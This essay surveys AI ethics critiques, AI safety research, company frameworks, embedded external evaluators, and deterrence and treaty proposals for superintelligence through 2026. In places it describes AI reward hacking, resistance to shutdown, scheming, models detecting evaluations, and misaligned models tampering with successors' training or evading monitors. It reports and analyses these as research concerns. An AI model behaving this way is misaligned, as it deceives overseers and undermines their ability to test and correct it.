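### The charge of "ethics washing"

Critics use "ethics washing" to mean publishing principles to look responsible and keep regulators away, and they have good evidence that it happens. Metcalf and colleagues often heard speakers at industry events present ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules, and one engineer told them that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the EU's expert group, complained in 2019 that the group had softened his proposed "red lines", including bans on autonomous weapons and social scoring,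 into mere concerns.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti replied in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that critics were letting companies define the word "ethics". Moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, including a company's, and people need it to judge laws as well as codes. Others prefer human rights, which have treaties and courts behind them. Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer, joked in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics" because it was so undefined. But a right to equal treatment does not determine which of the three error rates in the COMPAS dispute a court should equalise, so judges would need ethical argument too.

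The ethics owners made a more modest case for their procedures, which they knew were flawed but thought were better than nothing. The study found no reason to doubt their sincerity.

Events in Europe also weaken the claim that principles prevent regulation. Five years after the guidelines appeared, the EU had a binding law that bans social scoring, as Metzinger had wanted, although it exempts military AI. The United States still has no comparable federal law, but Congress had many reasons for inaction besides companies' promises. The charge is fair to some companies at some moments, such as one that drops a pledge once it becomes inconvenient, but not to the researchers who exposed flaws in those companies' products, some of whom lost their jobs over it.

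### Pope Leo's encyclical

Most of this work concerned how to use AI fairly, and little of it asked what AI should be for. Pope Leo XIV took up that question in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented on 25 May 2026. Its 245 paragraphs concern protecting the human person in the age of AI (Fátima Missionária, 2026). Leo writes that technology is not neutral, because it reflects the people who design, finance, regulate and use it, and that it "needs to be disarmed". He warns against concentrating power in a few hands and asks readers to look clearly at how digital products are made. He rejects both naive enthusiasm and sterile fear. In *A.I. and the human person*, the theologian Massaro (2026) finds Leo's judgements of the technology measured.

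This is a "thick" argument in Evans's sense, since it concerns the ends a society should pursue. It also gives weight to dignity and solidarity, which are central to Catholic social teaching but which the company and government lists had mostly neglected. Both came last in the 2019 survey. Pecoraro (2026), in *Il grande annuncio innovatore della Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that governing technology requires a culture capable of it, and that the Church can help provide one.

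Leo's encyclical does not bind governments. They will probably find his warning about concentrated power easier to use than the rest, because a competition authority can act on it without sharing his theology. His account of what human beings are for is much harder to turn into regulation, as theologians found in the 1970s.

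## AI safety research and the testing institutes, 2000–2026

While AI ethics researchers studied existing software, a second community worried that people would lose control of future AI systems more capable than humans. This community had its own founding texts, donors and websites long before companies and governments turned some of its ideas into rules and tests.

### From essays to a research agenda

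Fear of intelligent machines is much older than the field of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more efficient machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He initially wanted to speed up the development of superhuman AI, but within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe.

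In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concern its best-known illustration, a superhuman machine that is told to make paper clips and converts the Earth into paper clip factories. Even without malice, a machine with any goal has a reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because it can achieve more with more resources and less if someone switches it off. Critics have disputed the argument's assumptions that the machine pursues its goal relentlessly and that its makers failed to include everything they care about in that goal.

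Until quite recently most academics considered AI safety research "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the support of Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made it more respectable. In 2016 Dario Amodei and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated fears about AI as a set of engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover its own camera. Researchers could study such failures in existing software, so they no longer had to believe in superhuman machines to work on safety.

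In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. *Activism by the AI Community* reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the principles. Some concerned privacy and shared benefits, like those on the ethics lists. Others called for planning against catastrophic risks, and one called for cooperation among developers so that nobody cut corners on safety.

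The 2017 principles helped the field recruit by showing that respected scientists shared its concerns, but they did not oblige any developer to change its plans. Unlike the biologists' rules, they did not specify which experiments were dangerous or what precautions those experiments needed, and no major funder required its grantees to follow them.

### Donors and companies

Government agencies had little interest in the subject, so the field relied on private donors. Most were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the field through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt later that year. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The news outlet Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has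 given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer also complains that a small circle of donors dominates the field, a criticism it had no obvious motive to make, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

These donors gave money because they shared the researchers' fear, unlike the Air Force when it funded RAND. Researchers were therefore free to warn that AI might kill everyone, but their donors were unlikely to challenge that premise.

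Donations could not buy access to the most capable models, which by 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars each to train. Many safety researchers therefore went to work for the developers. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led its first large investment round. People who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic were now building it, arguing that others would do so anyway and that cautious developers should be among the leaders. Critics answered that another well-funded competitor would speed up the race.

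Company work also came with restrictions. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications. Researchers learned to avoid projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, but it fits what happened to Timnit Gebru's ethics team at Google.

### A close-knit community

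In their ethnography, Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that hold the field together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They described a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and takes a job at an AI company. By then, the same community has supplied the student's moral outlook, professional contacts and research questions. Its members also work in universities and policy organisations, so governments seeking advice on AI often meet people with similar views. Such a community is very close to what Haas meant by an epistemic community.

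The AI safety community is close and can work quickly. Many researchers post their results online without formal review because conferences publish too slowly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

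Findings in AI safety research are weakly checked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study of ten papers, none of which cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny and was judged by one person, but the study's margin of error still puts the true share of independently checked papers below about 28 per cent. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming" AI, which secretly works against its developers, with the ape language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour.

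### Safety and ethics as separate camps

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but several prominent ethics researchers objected. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collected the complaints that the AI safety and AI ethics camps make about each other, and argued that many researchers belong to neither.

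The ethics camp mainly objects that talk of human extinction draws money and regulators' attention away from people whom software already harms. Its members also say that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophe without evidence, rely on a faulty analogy with nuclear weapons, and are mostly affluent, highly educated white men.

Safety researchers answer that the ethics camp dismisses future dangers with insults, such as calling language models "spicy autocorrect", rather than with arguments. They say that if AI might escape human control, working only on its present harms neglects a much greater danger. Some engineers add that they cannot easily translate a demand for justice into changes to a model.

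The safety camp was right that AI would advance quickly, and dismissing language models as hype is no longer plausible. This does not prove that people will lose control of them. The charge that concern about extinction distracts from other harms is harder to judge. A donor who gives money to prevent extinction might never have paid for research on hiring software, but ministers and regulators have limited time, so attention to one danger can crowd out another.

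Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how rarely AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They classed papers that matched only one set of keywords as safety or ethics, and the rest as mixed. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations between co-authors fell within one field, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random pairing.

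How wide the gap between AI ethics and AI safety research looks depends on how the work is classified. "Transparency" was an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" a safety keyword, so two researchers could be put in different groups because of their vocabulary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simpler definition, under which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI is safety research. By that definition, most of the ethics papers would also be safety papers.

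The sorting also left a mixed group, which contained 51 per cent of authors with two or more papers. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for safety researchers (73.5), ethics researchers (68.2) and the whole network (83.1) fit together exactly if the calculation includes only links between people assigned to a camp. The headline figure therefore seems either to omit the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one camp.

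Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is weaker. In their summary, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps to 5 per cent of papers, but in their detailed results this figure refers to authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so a few prolific people would connect the two groups however one divided the network.

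Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how more than 3,500 papers treat the other field. They found that 95.4 per cent do not engage with it, 32 papers were openly confrontational, and 59 tried to connect the two fields' concerns. This looks more like indifference than hostility, since most papers don't discuss most neighbouring subjects. Research habits may also contribute to the separation. In a survey of 93 researchers from both fields, Bo and colleagues found that those with technical backgrounds tended to value studies of human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines.

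### Company frameworks and government institutes

In 2023 AI companies began adopting the safety camp's ideas as policy. That September Anthropic published a framework with levels modeled on the containment levels of biological laboratories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish theirs.

If a developer worries that its model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, its framework defines that ability in advance as a threshold. During and after training, staff test the model on laboratory problems, and they may compare how well people plan the work with and without its help. If the model reaches the threshold, or staff cannot rule out that it has, the developer must add safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better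 protection against theft of the model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out this danger.

AI companies' safety frameworks only partly resemble laboratory containment. Before starting an experiment, a biologist in 1977 knew which containment level she needed from the source of her DNA. An AI developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do. The biologist also answered to a university committee and a funder, while an AI company writes its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

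The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test AI models in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release, but neither institute could block a release.

Both institutes soon changed their names. In February 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would concentrate on serious crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The changes supported part of the ethics camp's complaint, because Britain had explicitly excluded bias, the camp's main subject. They probably also protected the testers, since a government that disliked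 regulation could still want to know whether a model might help attack its networks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies' reports on their own models need outside checking. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is one of the busiest reviewers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

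Reviewers who see only a finished report or model can miss risks that arise inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before the public can. During that time, a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could do damage, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone. METR had begun to look at this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

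In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms for METR at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives those for Apollo at OpenAI.

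| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports; OpenAI may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Main restriction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories of sensitive information | Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

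Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. He also thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contracting.

In its first results from Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

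That second finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, and METR published it anyway, which is good evidence that the arrangement is more than public relations. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Those examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings or withdraw from the arrangement.

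Trust also depends on independence, and the field is small. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about evaluators' independence and about the science of testing. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support and fund embedded evaluators. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, but they would still need a right of entry that no company could withdraw. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

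### The White House accord and the state laws

Several AI companies also made voluntary commitments to the federal government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

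Three states have gone further. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it will be the first to require annual independent audits, from 2028.

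These laws turn a company's promise to have a framework into a legal duty, but let the company decide much of what goes into it. The penalties are small for firms of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Illinois's audits could matter more, because a company would find it harder to ignore an auditor it was legally required to hire.

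### Models that suspect a test

Tests now affect what companies release and which safeguards they use, an influence AI ethics boards seldom had. But the tests are becoming harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

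An AI model that identifies a situation as a likely test does not necessarily change its behaviour. But if it behaves well, evaluators cannot easily tell whether it would do the same in a situation it did not identify as a test. Biologists in the 1970s did not have this problem because bacteria cannot recognise an experiment.

This is one of the best arguments for embedded evaluators. They can examine records of how a model behaved during training and in ordinary work, where it may have had less reason to suspect a test. In its assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misconduct that the company's monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Such records are better evidence than a staged test, but they cover only situations that have already arisen.

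### Restraint among competitors

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The delay was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

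The biologists' pause of 1974 worked because nobody seems to have broken it. An AI company that stops alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so the obvious remedy is for the leading companies to slow down together, as the 2017 principle against cutting corners implied.

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to coordinate on safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the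 US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their caution is understandable, because companies that agree to hold back products usually do it to raise prices, and a court cannot easily tell whether a pause is really for safety. Talks about test methods or security are probably much safer legally than an agreement to delay a model, but they would not slow the race. A government could order the same delay for every company under its authority without the companies having to agree with each other. So far the American accord and state laws require reports and audits, but none requires a company to stop.

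## Deterrence theory and treaty proposals for AI, 2017–2026

A government can order its own companies to slow AI development, but it can't order a rival country's companies to do the same. If American developers paused, Chinese developers might continue, and Chinese officials have the same worry about Americans. Strategists and arms controllers had worked on this kind of problem for decades, and from about 2017 some of them applied their ideas to AI.

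### How strategists came to AI

In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same month Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study of lessons from how the United States had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. The research agency of the American intelligence services had commissioned it. The agency's director, Jason Matheny, became head of RAND in 2022.

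RAND now has a programme on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts in AI, international relations and national security, which RAND commissioned with a University of Pennsylvania institute. The Air Force once paid for nearly all of RAND's work, but RAND now has other funders. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave it more than $15 million, partly for work on AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

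RAND researchers have also returned to game theory. They apply the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides of an arms race keep building, to the United States and China. Each may rush towards AGI for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive lead. The dilemma weakens if both governments decide that rushing is more dangerous than coming second. The analysis therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is, which strategists cannot determine themselves.

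### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known strategic theory of AI came from outside the profession. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Their argument has five steps:

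1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even learn to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. It could pull ahead suddenly. Once AI systems do AI research without human help, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", a lead of a few months might become an enormous gap in ability.
3. Rivals could not trust a promise that the winner would use its power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the winner lost control of its own system.
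4. They would therefore prefer to wreck the project before it succeeded, and they probably could. Training takes huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies whose security is often lax.
5. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance in the first place.

The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. The sabotage would start with covert tampering and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

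The threat deters only if the rival can notice a dangerous project in time, can stop it or delay it for long enough, and is willing to risk a war over it. The leading state must also believe all of this. The paper therefore recommends that governments tell each other what they would attack, build data centres far from cities, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. The 1972 treaty on missile defence had a similar logic, since each superpower agreed to leave its cities exposed. However, if Chinese intelligence can get into an exposed data centre, criminals might too, and the paper also recommends keeping powerful models away from them.

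Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. That figure would be 39 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

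### Visible thresholds

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a country can see missiles coming and recognize them as an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no such trigger, so a state could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that recursive self-improvement is itself a usable threshold, because a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors would clearly warrant disruption. They add that vague thresholds can also deter. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

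The blackout example supports the argument less than it seems to, because both governments would notice a blackout, whereas companies automate research gradually. Even METR's evaluators, working inside Anthropic, could not say for certain whether its models had crossed such a threshold. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with much less access.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how American analysts could misjudge China's AI development. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and order an unnecessary attack, or miss a new algorithm and do nothing until it was too late. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model built with much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. If each government fears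 such surprises and also fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike early. Strategists found the same crisis instability in missiles with several warheads.

Hendrycks, who edits the site that published this criticism, and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. Their first point is largely right, but a government that has already prepared its sabotage can act on a false report much faster than one that has not.

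### Attribution, retaliation and stakes

A nuclear attacker can expect its victim to know who fired, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a cyberattack can be made to look like someone else's work. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works by stopping the project, not by punishing an attacker, and an anonymous saboteur can ruin a training run as well as a known one.

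They also argue, though, that early, limited sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line. That works only if the rival knows who carried out the sabotage. If American officials blamed China for Russian sabotage, they might retaliate against the wrong country.

Retaliation poses another problem for MAIM. A second-strike force deters because it survives the first attack, but a saboteur's threat is credible only if the other side's response would be bearable, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites that case and two others, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyber operations against North Korea. Germany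 was already at war with the saboteurs, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States. None of the three cases shows how a great power at peace would respond to the destruction of its most valuable industry.

The most difficult objection comes from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who observed in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state which halts its programme gives up about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, deters because it destroys far more than the attacker's missiles. If a government values dominance at 100 times the loss from a ruined project, it should gamble whenever its chance of getting past the sabotage is better than 1 in 101.

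Sabotage would thus have to be almost certain to work, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that it would be. Developers save their progress and can restart a damaged run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. In the war games the essay describes, covert sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped them. To deter a determined government, a rival would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which brings both sides much closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that if projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would be left.

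Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to stop a project. The leading state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused every demand for openness. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it gives up much of the original claim, because a threat that slows a race and makes it more expensive is much weaker than one that prevents it.

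The stakes are also less certain than they were in 1945, when everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Delaney thinks many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Even a rival with superintelligence might still have to fear nuclear weapons, because dozens of warheads could remain usable if each country kept its launch systems disconnected from outside networks. In that case China would have much less reason to attack.

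Strategists at RAND have proposed something closer to Wohlstetter's advice about bombers than to leaving data centres exposed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead. This approach would fail if superintelligence could defeat every defence, but it seems the better choice while the United States and China remain only months apart in AI development, because resilience also helps against ordinary attacks. It would not address a system that escaped its developers' control.

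### Maas's three lessons

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas used nuclear history to assess whether treaties could restrain military AI. He avoided calling the whole competition over AI an arms race because most uses of AI are not military.

Maas argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once governments build those norms into treaties and institutions. Fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than forecasters in the 1960s predicted, which supports his argument, although alliances and the difficulty of making bomb fuel also held the numbers down. Small autonomous drones don't present a similar difficulty, because they need no rare material and most states could build them.

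He also argued that an organised epistemic community can start the process of arms control, as Adler claimed one did for the missile defence treaty. AI researchers already have the close networks this would require. But Soviet and American scientists talked about missile defence for several years before their governments negotiated, and AI models may change completely over a similar period.

Maas drew his most troubling lesson from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are unavoidable, however careful the operators are, in a system whose parts interact quickly and in ways nobody fully understands. Nuclear forces had many near misses, such as the false alarm of 1979. Maas concluded that many military AI systems would have the same weakness, and that promising "meaningful human control" would largely fail to fix it. A person adds little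 safety if they have only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation and no independent way to check it.

### What an inspector could count

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected civilian nuclear plants since the late 1950s. The new body would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, is modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. In Hatz's summary, participating states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to states that stayed out.

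The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency because its inspectors mainly check countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear states only have to accept inspections they volunteer for. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, the countries with the most to hide. New START, under which two rivals inspected each other's missiles, is a closer precedent.

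IAEA inspectors track plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one of them. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Very few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them.

| What to check | What an inspector could use | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers | Smuggled chips, old stockpiles, secret production |
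| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, waste heat | The purpose of the computing; work spread over small sites |
| Training runs | Records that the chips save during training | Runs on unregistered chips; improvements made afterwards |
| Finished models | Tests, if the developer gives access | Copies, since a model is a file |
| Algorithms | Almost nothing | Ideas in researchers' heads |

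In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how checks on AI training might work. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and methods used. An inspector could later read the snapshots from a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the record was accurate. Other inspectors would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret supply.

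Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A data centre with 30,000 chips would reach the limit in a little over three months, while a smuggler with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors can therefore lose track of many chips and still detect a violation. This makes their task much easier than accounting for plutonium, where a few missing kilograms are enough for a bomb.

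Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation. If new methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a sixth, 5,000 chips could do the work of the original 30,000. After a second improvement of that size, about 830 could. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling, and each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. MIRI adds that developers can make a model considerably more capable after its main training, in ways they do not fully foresee.

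Inspectors would also face the dual-use problem that led the 1946 consultants to reject inspection as the main safeguard. A data center could be used to answer customers' questions or to run thousands of automated AI researchers, and the two uses look much alike from outside. This is especially awkward for Hendrycks, because automated research is the threshold he most wants to enforce.

MIRI proposes setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, much as the 1946 consultants set theirs at uranium mines. This would be far easier to verify than a rule about automated research, but it would delay harmless medical and commercial uses. Governments that expect great wealth from AI are unlikely to accept it soon.

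Mauricio Baker was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He judged that, with enough preparation, verifying AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips need be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes developing ways to check hardware without exposing company secrets. Governments need to pay for this work before they agree on a treaty, just as the satellites used to verify the 1972 arms control agreements were in orbit before those agreements were signed.

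### The United States and China

Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far produced nothing for inspectors to check. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, the White House announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

*'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi pressed for safeguards on a visit to the White House on 24 September 2026, while Trump resisted curbs. The US government afterwards announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel may prove useful if AI agents from one country break into networks in the other, because officials would urgently need to know whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. Like the 1963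 hotline, the channel requires no inspectors, and the two governments do not have to agree on a definition of dangerous AI to use it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's account was broader and vaguer, and called for AI to stay "always under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

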